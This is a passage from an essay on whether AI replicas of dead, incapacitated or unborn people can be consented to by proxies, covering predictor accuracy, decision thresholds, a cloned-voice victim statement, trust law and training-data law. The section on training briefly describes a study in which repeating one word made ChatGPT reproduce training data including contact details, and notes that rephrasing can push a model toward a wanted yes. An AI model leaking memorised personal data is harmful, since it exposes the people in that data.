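*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues, describes the first working model of this kind to use machine learning. They used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict only whether someone would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, another added information that health records usually contain, and a third added personal values and attitudes. The best result was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

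Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast about the study, reports that partners predicted a person's wishes correctly about 58% of the time and the demographic model more than 60% of the time. The strongest predictors were demographic facts such as age and sex, which gives little support to the hope that a machine will capture what was distinctive about a person.

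The result looks more modest against the average-answer baseline. In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which used the same Swiss survey, 65% of respondents wanted resuscitation. Answering yes for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model beat that by only five or six points. The partners may also have predicted better than their 58% accuracy suggests. If 58% were right and about 27% were wrong, as in Meier and colleagues' overlapping sample, then roughly 15% didn't guess. Of those who did, about 68% were right, the same as in the 2006 review. The two samples differ slightly, so this is only approximate.

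Only 9% of respondents in the resuscitation study correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of survival after resuscitation outside a hospital. A model that predicts their answers perfectly would therefore reproduce many choices based on a mistake. People who have never used a replica may be just as badly informed about what they would be accepting or refusing.

One personalised language model has a higher figure, but it seems to rest on very few people. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine in Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The page cites a study by Sim and colleagues in which 15 participants endorsed exactly that share of recommendations after seeing them. Only 75% of the recommendations matched the participants' earlier choices. The lower figure is the relevant one for an absent person, because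 someone who has died cannot be persuaded by a good recommendation.

Giving a general model examples of a person's choices has had uneven results. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of treatment choices. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of how each respondent had allocated kidneys, and the models barely improved. A much simpler program, fitted separately to each respondent's examples, reached 82% accuracy when respondents had to choose one patient or the other, so the examples did contain their preferences but the language models used them poorly. Newer models may do better, though none can recover a preference that isn't evident in the person's records.

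### How faithful replicas are in general

Park and colleagues (2024) tested replicas on a much wider range of questions. They interviewed 1,052 people about their lives, gave a language model each transcript, and had the resulting agent answer survey questions that the person had also answered. The figure people usually quote, 85% (86% in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026)), is not the share of answers the agents got right.

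People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often use test-retest normalisation, which divides a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency when asked again later. Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 people 500 questions over three rounds for Twin-2K-500, a dataset published in 2025, and held back 88 questions to test the replicas. The basic replicas were right 71.7% of the time. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* puts this at about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

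The adjustment is fair, because a model shouldn't be penalised for failing to predict a person's inconsistency, but it makes adjusted scores easy to miscompare with raw ones. Earp and colleagues suggest that a medical predictor with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates, but the surrogates' 68% is a raw score. If patients repeated their answers as often as the people in Twin-2K-500 did, the surrogates' normalised score would be about 83%. That figure is only rough, because medical questions differ from survey questions, but most of the apparent gap between 68% and 85% comes from the change of scale.

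Normalisation also doesn't show whether a replica has captured an individual. A model that rates everyone as average on shyness will usually make small errors, because most people are close to average, but it has no information about any particular person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted personality scores. In many cases the predictions stayed near the population average, and the clearest signs of individual prediction came from a few combinations of model and trait. GPT-4 did best, but its success was limited. This matters most for people with unusual views, whom a proxy is also most likely to get wrong.

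More information about a person may not solve the problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer profiles fail to make replicas faithful to individuals, but *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that fuller profiles improved a model's predictions of how people would rate mailers. How a developer organises the information may also matter. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that summarising the interviews barely reduced accuracy in Park and colleagues' study, while a summary did worse than the full record in Twin-2K-500. So a company that says it has "ten years of his messages" has said little about how well its replica would predict him.

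None of these studies asked whether people would want to be emulated, and there seems to be no published test of anyone's ability to predict that wish. Researchers could easily run one by asking living people in private whether they would allow a text chatbot for their family, a voice clone or a public performance, and then asking their relatives and a predictor to guess the answers. In Iwasaki's survey, 59% of people did not want friends to recreate them, so always guessing no would be right at least 59% of the time. Until someone runs the test, a company that uses an accuracy figure from medicine is assuming that people's wishes about replicas are as predictable as their wishes about resuscitation.

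### How sure a proxy needs to be

Suppose, generously, that a predictor of whether people would allow a replica of themselves is right 70% of the time, both for those who would allow one and for those who would refuse. It predicts that the father would have allowed his. The chance that this prediction is correct also depends on how common such permission is among people like him. The table shows this with invented figures for two groups of 100 people.

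| | 60 would allow a replica | 30 would allow a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of yes | 42 | 21 |
| Mistaken predictions of yes | 12 | 21 |
| Chance that a predicted yes is correct | 78% | 50% |

In the first group, the predictor gives a yes for 70% of the 60 people who would agree and, wrongly, for 30% of the 40 who would not. It is equally accurate in the second group, but most people there would refuse, so half of its yes answers are wrong. The second group is probably closer to reality, since only 28% of Iwasaki's respondents said they would want friends to recreate them.

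Whether 78% is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the person would have allowed the replica, h the harm of making one that he would have refused, and b the loss from not making one that he would have wanted. Permission risks an expected harm of (1 − p)h, and refusal risks an expected loss of pb. Permission is the better choice when

pb > (1 − p)h, which rearranges to p > h/(h + b).

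If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as it was for the executor who received no fee. If a wrongful replica is four times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The probability that someone with a predicted yes would have consented is then just below the threshold in the first group and far below it in the second. For that probability to reach 80%, the predictor would have to be right about 73% of the time in the first group and about 90% in the second.

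The ratio of four to one is only an example. A ratio closer to one might be enough for a private text chatbot that the daughter can delete. An advertising campaign in the father's voice needs a much higher ratio, because strangers will hear it and nobody can make them forget it. Whoever sets the ratio should do so before seeing the prediction, or they will be tempted to choose one that the prediction satisfies.

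Several sources together can reach a threshold that one cannot. In the second group the odds start at 3 to 7, and each independent yes from a source that is right 70% of the time multiplies them by 7/3. Two such answers bring the chance to 70%, and three bring it to 84%. But the sources must be independent. If the daughter formed her opinion by rereading her father's messages and the model learned from the same messages, both may make the same mistake. Her brother's answer also adds little if he and his sister are relying on the same remark.

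### A dead man's statement in court

In May 2025, an Arizona judge heard a claim about what a dead man would have said, delivered in a clone of his voice. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot the man, a 37-year-old Army veteran named Christopher Pelkey, during a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury had convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. While preparing the statement that a victim's family may make before sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, kept thinking about what her brother would want to say, so she wrote a script for him. Her husband and a friend made it into a video using a photograph of Pelkey and the cloned voice.

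In the video, the replica told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. Wales herself had not forgiven him. She asked for the maximum sentence in her own statement but did not have the replica ask for it. The video began with an explanation that viewers were watching an AI version of Pelkey.

The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and had heard the forgiveness in it. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested. Horcasitas appealed, and the Arizona Court of Appeals ruled in *State v. Horcasitas* on 30 September 2026. Such an appeal concerns whether the sentencing was lawful, so it cannot establish whether Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas.

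Wales may well have been right about her brother. She knew him closely, and the script went against what she wanted, so she was probably not projecting her own feelings onto him. That makes it more believable than a script in which he demanded the maximum sentence. Her limits were good, and other families could adopt them.

But the video gave the court no more evidence of Pelkey's wishes than Wales could have given herself. If she had said "I believe my brother would have forgiven you", the judge would have had the same information, known that the belief was hers, and been able to ask why she held it. When a video shows the dead man making the same claim, a listener may respond to it as his testimony, even after a disclaimer. A proxy should therefore state a claim about someone's wishes in her own words, with her reasons, before anyone hears it in the person's voice.

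### Why a replica cannot authorise its own making

Suppose that, as a shortcut, the company offers to build the daughter a trial version of her father from his messages, so she can ask it whether he would have agreed. She asks, and it answers warmly that he would have been delighted.

By then the company has already done part of what it needed permission to do. To find out whether he would have objected, it has trained a model on his messages and made something that speaks as him.

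The answer is also only as reliable as the replica, and the daughter cannot check whether her father would have given the same one. If the company designed the replica to be pleasant, it may say yes for that reason. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question can change a language model's answer, so a company that keeps rephrasing the question may eventually get a yes.

Even a perfectly accurate replica would lack the authority to consent for the father. It could show the daughter what he would have said, which is hypothetical consent, but it could not waive his claims, because he never gave it the power to act for him. Its permission would have the same defect as a letter appointing a stranger as the father's agent, signed by the stranger in his role as that agent.

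Any attempt to discover the father's wishes must use what he left behind, but not every use needs permission. The daughter can reread his messages without permission to find out whether he would have minded a chatbot, because he sent them to her to read and rereading them produces no imitation of him. A search tool on her own phone does little more. A predictor goes further, so somebody other than the predictor has to authorise it, ideally a person who doesn't want the replica. That person could allow a model to run on a local computer for this purpose alone and require its deletion afterwards. Its answer would be evidence to set beside the brother's memories, and permission for the replica would still have to come from someone with the authority to give it.

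A predicted no should carry more weight than a predicted yes. In the second group in the table, where 30 of 100 people would allow a replica, about 84% of the predicted noes would be correct. Acting on a mistaken no is also the less serious error if making a replica of someone who would have refused is worse than not making one of someone who would have allowed it. A company that builds a predictor should agree in advance to stop if it predicts a no, and should not build a second one in the hope of a yes.

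Predictors would be far more useful while people can still correct them. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a model could draft a directive for the person to approve or edit. When Ruth signed up at 68, her company could have shown her its guesses about what she would allow if she developed dementia, or if her grandchildren wanted the replica to give them advice. She might have crossed out half of them. Her corrections would have been her own decisions, and Daniel would not have to guess at them now.

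## What a trustee can permit for people not yet born

Substituted judgment and best interests give a trustee little help in deciding for a person who will be born in 2090. The trustee cannot search her messages for signs of what she wants, as the daughter could search her father's, or watch how she reacts, as Daniel can watch Ruth react to her replica. A preference predictor could learn only from people who already exist. She is also not yet a particular person, because the decision itself may affect whether she or somebody else is born.

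Trustees can act for people not yet born because they don't need to know who the beneficiaries are. If a grandmother leaves land in trust for "my descendants", the trustees owe duties to everyone who fits that description, including people born long after her death. (In England a new trust can last 125 years.) The trustees must look after the land on the terms she set, and they can do most of this without guessing anyone's opinions.

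### How the law binds people who do not exist

Trustees sometimes want to do something that the trust's terms don't allow. Adult beneficiaries can agree to a change for themselves, even if it is a bad deal. In England and Wales, the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* lets a court approve a change on behalf of children, adults without capacity and "any person unborn". The court can approve a change for an unborn person only if it would benefit that person. The law firm Farrer & Co's *Varying trusts* describes this as the court providing the consent that these beneficiaries can't give.

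The benefit need not be perfect. Teverson (2019), in *Duke of Somerset v Others*, was satisfied that changes to the duke's 1971 settlement benefited the unborn "taken as a whole". The benefit also need not be financial. In the late 1960s the Court of Appeal refused to let a family move its trusts to Jersey to save tax, because Lord Denning thought the children would gain more from growing up in England.

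American trust law often lets a relative act for someone not yet born. Under section 304 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law, a person with "a substantially identical interest" in a particular question can represent and bind an unborn person, but only as far as the two have no conflict of interest. The Maine Legislature enacted the rule as *Representation by person having substantially identical interest*, and Florida copied the rule word for word, according to PTM Trust and Estate Law. For example, an adult grandchild might bind unborn cousins who will share the same fund, without anyone going to court.

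If no relative is suitable, a court can appoint a guardian ad litem, usually a lawyer, to represent the unborn in one legal case. The Uniform Trust Code also provides for a representative who can act outside litigation. That representative may consider the general benefit to living members of the unborn person's family. This is a weakness, because they are often the ones who want the trust changed. An English judge, by contrast, has to find a benefit to the unborn person herself.

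### A replica licensed for a century

Suppose Clara, a novelist who died last year, left her recordings, letters and copyrights in trust. Her two children receive the income for life, and the capital then goes to her later descendants. A company offers £2 million for an exclusive licence to run a replica of her for 100 years. The trust allows licences of up to ten years, so the trustees ask for the power to grant a longer one.

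Under the English Act, the judge would look at where the money goes. The judge must refuse if the trustees plan to pay it all to Clara's children, because her unborn descendants would inherit a century of restrictions and none of the money. If the trustees add it to the capital, the offer looks generous, because ten successive ten-year licences at £300,000 each, adjusted for inflation, would be worth only about £1.1 million today at an interest rate of 3%.

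However, Clara's descendants would also lose the power to stop the replica. A child born in 2090 might grow up with a replica of their great-great-grandmother advertising cruises and commenting on elections, and nobody in the family could end it. British copyright in Clara's novels will run out 70 years after her death. Anyone could then use the novels for the last thirty years of the licence, but the contract would still stop the trustees from supporting a different replica. A judge should approve the deal only if it gives the adult descendants alive at the time a chance to end the licence, perhaps every ten years.

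Under Section 304, the same person may be able to represent people not yet born on one part of a deal but not another. Clara's daughter receives income now, so she can't represent people who will receive capital later. Clara's granddaughter Maya, who is 25, will share the capital with cousins not yet born. Her interest in whether £2 million is a fair price is nearly the same as theirs, so she could probably bind them on that, but not on the length of the licence, because she will probably be dead for at least its last thirty years. If the company has offered her a job on the project, she has a conflict of interest on both points.

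A guardian ad litem with no share in the trust could demand an independent valuation and insist on the right to end the licence. But the guardian's role would end with the court case, in the first of the hundred years. None of these representatives can give Clara's permission, because they speak for her descendants as beneficiaries of the trust. The trustees would still have to ask what she wanted.

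### The planet as a trust

The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss (1984) argues in *The Planetary Trust* that humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all generations, so each generation is both a trustee and a beneficiary. United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* lists the duties that follow: each generation must preserve the diversity of resources so that later people have options, pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it, and keep access to it fair.

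A trustee can preserve quality while losing diversity. Moving a fund from two energy companies and a computer company into a single oil company may preserve its value but leave the beneficiaries far more exposed to risk. Likewise, a generation could keep its air and water clean and still lose most of its plant species.

The theory only requires trustees to leave future people resources flexible enough to serve whatever values they turn out to have. Trustees can therefore act for them without predicting what they will prefer, but the theory gives much more guidance about what to keep than about what to allow.

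In a family trust, a trustee is often also a beneficiary, but another beneficiary can sue if the trustee takes too much. The planetary trust has no founding document, and Anstee-Wedderburn's *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* found in 2014 that international law did not recognise the principle as binding. The United Nations University account acknowledges that the living have a strong incentive to define their duties in their own favour, so it proposes group rights for future generations, enforced by a guardian.

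Some philosophers deny that people not yet born can have rights. On the will theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains, a right belongs only to someone who can exercise it against others, and remote future people have no power over anyone alive today. On the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests, even if the holder can't demand or waive it. The interest theory fits the unborn better, but consenting for them means waiving their rights, and the theory doesn't show that anyone else may do that.

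### When the decision changes who is born

Derek Parfit raised a deeper difficulty, the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on which two people conceive a child and exactly when, and large policies change who meets whom. The European Commission estimated that Erasmus, its student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not have existed if their parents had stayed at home.

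Suppose a government can conserve a resource or use it up. Ana will be born in 2200 if it conserves, and Ben will be born instead if it doesn't. The numbers measure how well their lives go, and any life above zero is worth living.

| Policy | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 80 | never exists |
| Deplete | never exists | 50 |

Depletion seems worse because the person alive in 2200 has a life worth 50 points rather than 80. But the 30-point gap is between Ben and Ana, and isn't a loss to Ben, who would never have existed under conservation. Most philosophers find it hard to accept that a trustee who allows depletion has not wronged Ben, but this follows if an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone and depletion is not bad for him.

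Parfit suggested that if a person is glad to be alive, others might treat her as having waived any right that her creation violated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. But conserving resources and depleting them would lead to different people being born, and each group would consent to the policy that led to its existence. A trustee who relies on what future people would say can therefore justify either policy, provided that it leaves them with lives worth living.

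One solution is to judge outcomes by how well people's lives go, whoever those people are. By this standard, depletion is the worse choice, since 80 is more than 50. But if we judge by total wellbeing, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish, a result Parfit called repugnant.

Another reply, the threshold view, is that an act can harm Ben by bringing him into existence below a minimum level that people are owed, even though he could not have existed above it. On this view, depletion harms him if the minimum is 60 but not if it is 40, and there is no agreement about where to set it.

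Gregory Kavka's case of the slave child supports setting a minimum standard. A couple sign a $50,000 contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract that child would almost certainly never have existed. Hardly anyone thinks this excuses the couple. The philosopher David Velleman adds that a child does not waive its birthright by being glad to have been born.

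The reply closest to trust law is that duties can be owed to whoever comes to exist. Herstein (2009), in *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations*, considers treating types of future people, rather than particular individuals, as holders of legal rights. Rahul Kumar argues that we can know what an employer owes an employee without knowing who either is, and that a particular person can complain if someone breaches the duties owed to people in that position. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, objects that the general type may have a reason to reject resource depletion while the particular person has none, and that in this kind of moral theory only the reasons of actual people count.

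Martin's objection is serious for the moral theory, but a trust can largely avoid it. If trustees sell an asset too cheaply, a court compares the fund with what it should have contained and can order the trustees to make up the difference. The court doesn't ask whether a beneficiary would have existed if the trustees had obtained a better price. Negligence law, by contrast, requires the claimant to be worse off, so most courts have rejected "wrongful life" claims, in which a disabled child sues over medical negligence without which the child would not have been born.

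The comparison with a trustee works only if the inheritance is something like a fund. A court can assess the condition of a forest or an archive. But no one can say what the correct balance would be for a set of attitudes, or for values that somebody has fixed in an AI system for later generations.

### Agreement from behind a veil

John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society. The United Nations University account applies the veil to time. A generation that did not know when it would live would want to inherit the planet in at least as good a condition as any earlier generation had it. The veil seems to remove the bias in the last example, because neither Ana nor Ben would know which policy had produced them.

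But somebody has to decide who stands behind the veil of ignorance. If only the people who will actually exist are there, who they are already depends on the policy they are choosing. If everyone who could exist is there, nearly all of them will never be born, and they might choose the largest possible population, however poor, to improve their chances of being born.

The veil also hides people's religion, tastes and loyalties, so they could agree only to things that are useful whatever they value, such as clean water and the ability to change course. They could not agree to a century of Clara's replica, because some people would love it and others would hate it, and nobody behind the veil knows which kind they are. Trustees can therefore derive duties from this method, but few specific permissions.

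### Offices that speak for the future

Several governments have appointed advocates for the rights of people yet to be born. United Nations University's *How guardian future generations can transform global policymaking* calls them "guardians".

Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. The commission could demand information from ministries and give opinions on bills in most fields except defence and foreign affairs. It could not veto a bill, but it could delay a vote by asking for time to prepare an opinion. Some members of parliament thought it interfered too much. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post.

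Hungary's first commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. He investigated complaints about environmental harm, and he could take part in court cases and ask authorities to suspend decisions that threatened serious damage. In 2012, government reforms made the independent post a deputy to the general human-rights ombudsman, with weaker powers. Even at its strongest, the office relied on complaints from living residents, whose interest in clean air overlapped with that of later generations.

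Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner can review how public bodies plan for the long term and can recommend changes. Those bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to meet the same goal. In 2019 the First Minister rejected a new motorway near Newport that the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. He cited its cost as well as the environment, so her influence is hard to judge. When parents tried to use the law to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge held that its duties were too general for individuals to enforce in this way.

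Of the three offices, politicians removed or weakened the two that could most easily obstruct them and kept the one that mainly advises. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but a trustee has a reason not to refuse too often if opponents can abolish the post.

The United Nations has not yet appointed a special envoy for future generations. In September 2024 member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and took note of a proposal to create the post. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, reports that the UN's budget committee declined to fund it in June 2025. The UN's *Paragraph 32(a)* lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and the organisation's finances. Even a funded envoy would have had no power to stop anything. The terms of reference described in SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* cover supporting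 member states, joining intergovernmental discussions and helping the UN system apply the declaration.

The European Union has moved faster. Glenn Micallef is its first commissioner for intergenerational fairness, according to the European Youth Portal's *Intergenerational fairness*, and in March 2026 the European Commission adopted its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026). Tilbury explains that the strategy adds a "youth check" to the EU's formal rules for making policy, so that major proposals are screened for their effects on young people. It also includes plans for an index of fairness between generations and a progress report in early 2028. The Good Lobby's *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) argues that the strategy lacks concrete measures.

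*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Micallef*, which presents the strategy, mentions a chair for "those not yet born, or those too young to speak for themselves". Those two groups should probably not share a chair. A twenty-year-old can expect to live much longer than most ministers, but would not qualify under section 304 to represent someone born in 2150. Both may want a stable climate, but if the government borrows to build cheap housing, the twenty-year-old gets a house and the person born in 2150 may have to repay the debt.

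### People who pretend to be the future

Japanese researchers have tried appointing someone to represent people not yet born. In *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016), students played a game in groups of three, with each group representing one generation. The first group could choose to share 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group. After three groups in a row had taken the larger sum, the fourth could share at most 900 yen.

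In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to speak for the generations that would follow. Of these groups, 60% chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28% of the groups without such a member. That is a large effect for one person with no extra votes and nothing to offer the other two, but 40% of the groups with such a member still took the larger sum.

In *Future Design*, Saijo (2019) recalls that a colleague answered his proposal by describing the Iroquois, who considered decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come. The idea was first tried in the Japanese town of Yahaba, where some residents discussed local plans as if they were living in 2060.

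The experiment shows that a spokesperson can make people care more about those who come later. It didn't test whether the spokesperson knows what those later people want, because the rules of the game had already settled that every later group wanted more yen. A student speaking for Clara's descendants could argue well for keeping the trust's capital intact, but would have to invent their opinion of the replica.

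### A trustee whom nobody can sue

In a family trust, a dishonest trustee often gets caught because some living beneficiary is losing money too. If everyone alive gains and only people born later lose, nobody alive has much reason to complain. The unborn can't dismiss the trustee or correct a mistaken idea of what they need. English law lets beneficiaries with a future interest sue after that interest becomes theirs to enjoy, however long ago the breach occurred. By then the trustees may be dead, and money may not repair the harm they allowed.

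English courts generally refuse to enforce a private trust that has a purpose but no beneficiary who could bring a case. They make an exception for charities, because the Attorney General can sue on their behalf. A public official could do the same for the unborn, but one who answers to the present government would be poorly placed to challenge its decisions.

Courts can also let living people sue on behalf of those not yet born. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences for themselves and future generations. The ruling let the case proceed but did not cancel any licences. This approach works when the children and later generations want the same thing, but fails when the claimants would benefit from a settlement that leaves later generations with the damage.

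A sunset clause ends a permission on a fixed date unless people alive at that date renew it, so nobody has to bring a complaint. Clara's descendants could decline to renew without proving that the trustees had acted badly. The clause is weaker if the descendants have come to depend on the fee, or if only the company knows how the replica works.

Trustees can also permit only what later people could undo at a reasonable cost. For the replica, the company might have to keep Clara's original recordings separate from anything the system generates, and set aside money to shut the system down. Deleting the system would still not restore the family's own memories of her. This precaution does not help when the permitted act creates the person it affects, as with an emulation that does not exist until somebody runs it.

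### Why a refusal is easier to trust

A trustee for the unborn can conserve and refuse more credibly than it can consent. To conserve something, the trustee only needs to know that later people may find it useful. Refusing usually leaves the decision to people who will know their own minds, while an irreversible permission takes it from them. A refusal is also easier to trust because it is probably not meant to please the living, who appoint the trustee and usually gain from a permission. Sometimes, though, the living gain from a refusal, as when homeowners oppose new housing in the name of future residents.

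The best argument against this conclusion is that refusing is also a decision, and often can't be reversed. If Clara's trustees refuse to let anyone copy her tapes, the tapes may decay before her great-grandchildren can hear them. A guardian who could only refuse might have stopped earlier generations from building sewers and railways, which shaped the lives of millions who had no say. English judges have been consenting for unborn beneficiaries since 1958, and few people think they lack the authority. On this view, a trustee should consider whether the unborn will benefit and be as willing to consent as to refuse.

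This argument refutes any rule that a trustee must always refuse. It has to rest on benefits that almost anyone would recognise, such as not dying of cholera. People today being glad of the railways isn't enough, because many of them would not exist without the railways, and Ben is glad of depletion for the same reason. Judges approving changes to trusts can usually point to widely recognised benefits, which justify their decisions more than any consent does.

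The argument is much weaker if the benefit depends on what later people will value. Clara's trustees could have her tapes copied now, because a descendant who dislikes the copies can ignore them. They could also defend a ten-year licence for the replica if they had good evidence that Clara would have accepted it and if her descendants could decide whether to renew it. They could not defend the hundred-year licence by saying that people born in 2090 would have agreed to it.

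## Training models on the records of absent people

A company might also ask Clara's trustees for her tapes, which it would combine with thousands of hours of other people's speech to train a system that transcribes regional accents. The system would not reproduce her voice, so a right over her likeness hardly matters. But the tapes are private, and whether the company needs permission depends first on what training does with them.

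### What training does with a record

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to calculate how likely each possible next word is. One of the father's letters might contain the sentence "the boat leaked again". The training program feeds in "the boat leaked", and the model gives "again" a probability, p, of 2%. The program scores the error as −ln p, which is 3.9 here and would be 0.7 if p were 50%. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the error and moves on to other text. Training on speech or medical scans works in much the same way, except that the model may predict a transcript or a radiologist's diagnosis.

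After training, the developer can delete the letter and the model will work as before. Usually nobody can extract the letter from the model, but models do memorise some passages. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began reproducing text from its training data, including people's contact details. Larger models memorise more, and a letter that appears many times in the training data, because people have copied it onto many websites, is more likely to be memorised than one that appears once.

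Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. An archive of ten thousand letters might contain 4 million tokens, or about one part in four million of that total. But if the daughter's company fine-tunes a finished model, meaning it trains the model further, on her father's messages, they may be the only text it uses, and the training may go through them several times. His private remarks are then much more likely to appear in the model's answers.

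Fine-tuning also has a different purpose from general training. A general model learns mostly what the father's sentences have in common with everyone else's, while a model fine-tuned on his archive learns what was distinctive about his. Permission to "use my letters for language research" describes general training but not fine-tuning. Permission for fine-tuning should specify the company, the purpose, who may question the model and whether anyone may pass it on.

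Some companies instead keep the records in a searchable store and give relevant passages to a general model when someone asks a question. This leaves a complete copy on the company's computers, but the company can delete that copy easily, whereas removing one person's influence from a trained model is hard. A proxy should ask which method the company uses.

### Writing that the heirs own

An estate's authority is clearest over writing, because copyright passes to heirs. The 70-year term that applies to Clara's novels in Britain is also the general rule in the European Union and, for most works by individual authors since 1978, in the United States. Copyright covers emails as well as novels, so the father left copyrights even if he published nothing. If his two children inherit them jointly, American law normally lets either child grant a non-exclusive licence, provided that child shares any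 profit with the other. In Britain, both would have to agree.

A developer needs the licence only if training without one would infringe copyright. American law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use, and courts are still deciding when training qualifies. In a case against the AI company Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that companies may train on books they bought legally but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The $1.5 billion settlement of that case became final on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

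Heirs can claim a dead author's share of that money. Eligibility depends on owning the right to reproduce the book, according to the official claim form from Anthropic Copyright Settlement, so an heir can collect whether or not the author would have welcomed the training. But heirs have to come forward. Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025) explains that if only one co-author files a claim, that co-author may receive the entire author's share. A dead co-author's heirs could lose their half because nobody told them about the case.

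The legal start-up Ross trained a research tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In September 2026 a federal appeals court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use, because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's system was not generative and competed more directly than the models in the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

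Clara's trustees would therefore have a good case against a company that trained on her novels to sell new books in her series. If a developer bought the novels and trained on them along with millions of other books, the trustees might be unable to refuse. Neither ruling involved private papers like her letters. In 1987 a federal appeals court stopped a biographer from quoting and closely paraphrasing J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters, even though the recipients had given them to libraries. Congress later made clear that fair use can extend to unpublished work, but a court can still count the lack of publication against the copier.

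### Personal data after death

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal information, does not cover dead people's data, though recital 27 lets member states make their own rules for it. In *From bones to bytes*, Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025) compare this gap to one that grave robbers once used. A medical professor in Dublin told his students that the law could not punish them for taking a corpse, but that they could be hanged for taking a stocking with it. Similarly, a daughter who inherited the copyright in her father's letters can sue a stranger who copies them, but she may have no claim over a log of everywhere he went.

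France lets people leave directions about what happens to their data after they die and name someone to carry them out. If they leave none, their heirs have narrower rights, mainly to settle the estate and close accounts. Italy lets relatives with good family reasons, among others, exercise rights such as access and erasure. Spain gives similar rights to heirs and people close to the dead person. In both countries a person can forbid this in advance, with some exceptions. Denmark applies data protection law for ten years after death. All four countries passed these rules between 2016 and 2018, before chatbots were common. A relative's right to see or erase data does not obviously include a right to consent to training.

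Living people who lack capacity keep the full protection of the law, but the law does not always require a company to ask for their consent. In 2024 Meta announced that it would train AI on British adults' public posts unless they objected. Ruth has the same right to object as anyone else, but she might not understand the notice, so Daniel would have to hear about it and object for her.

For 50 years after a patient's death, American privacy rules protect identifiable health records held by hospitals and insurers, though an executor can authorise their release. A hospital can also release them without authorisation to researchers who declare that they need them solely for research on the dead. For living patients, an ethics or privacy board can waive authorisation if the privacy risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. In England, a doctor's duty of confidence continues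 after the patient's death, though regulators can allow some medical research without consent.

### What Henrietta Lacks's family can refuse

Henrietta Lacks's descendants had no control over the genetic information in her cells under copyright or data protection law, but since 2013 they have helped decide who may study it. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took a sample of her cervical tumour without her knowledge. She died that year at 31. Her cells, known as HeLa, became the first human cells to grow indefinitely in a laboratory, and her relatives did not find out about them until 1973.

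In March 2013 a German team published the HeLa genome online. This broke no law, but it upset Henrietta Lacks's family, because the sequence could reveal inherited traits. In *Biospecimen policy*, Hudson and Collins (2013) describe three options that they and other officials from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then discussed with family members. The NIH could publish the data openly, release it only to researchers who applied, or withhold it. The relatives unanimously chose the second option.

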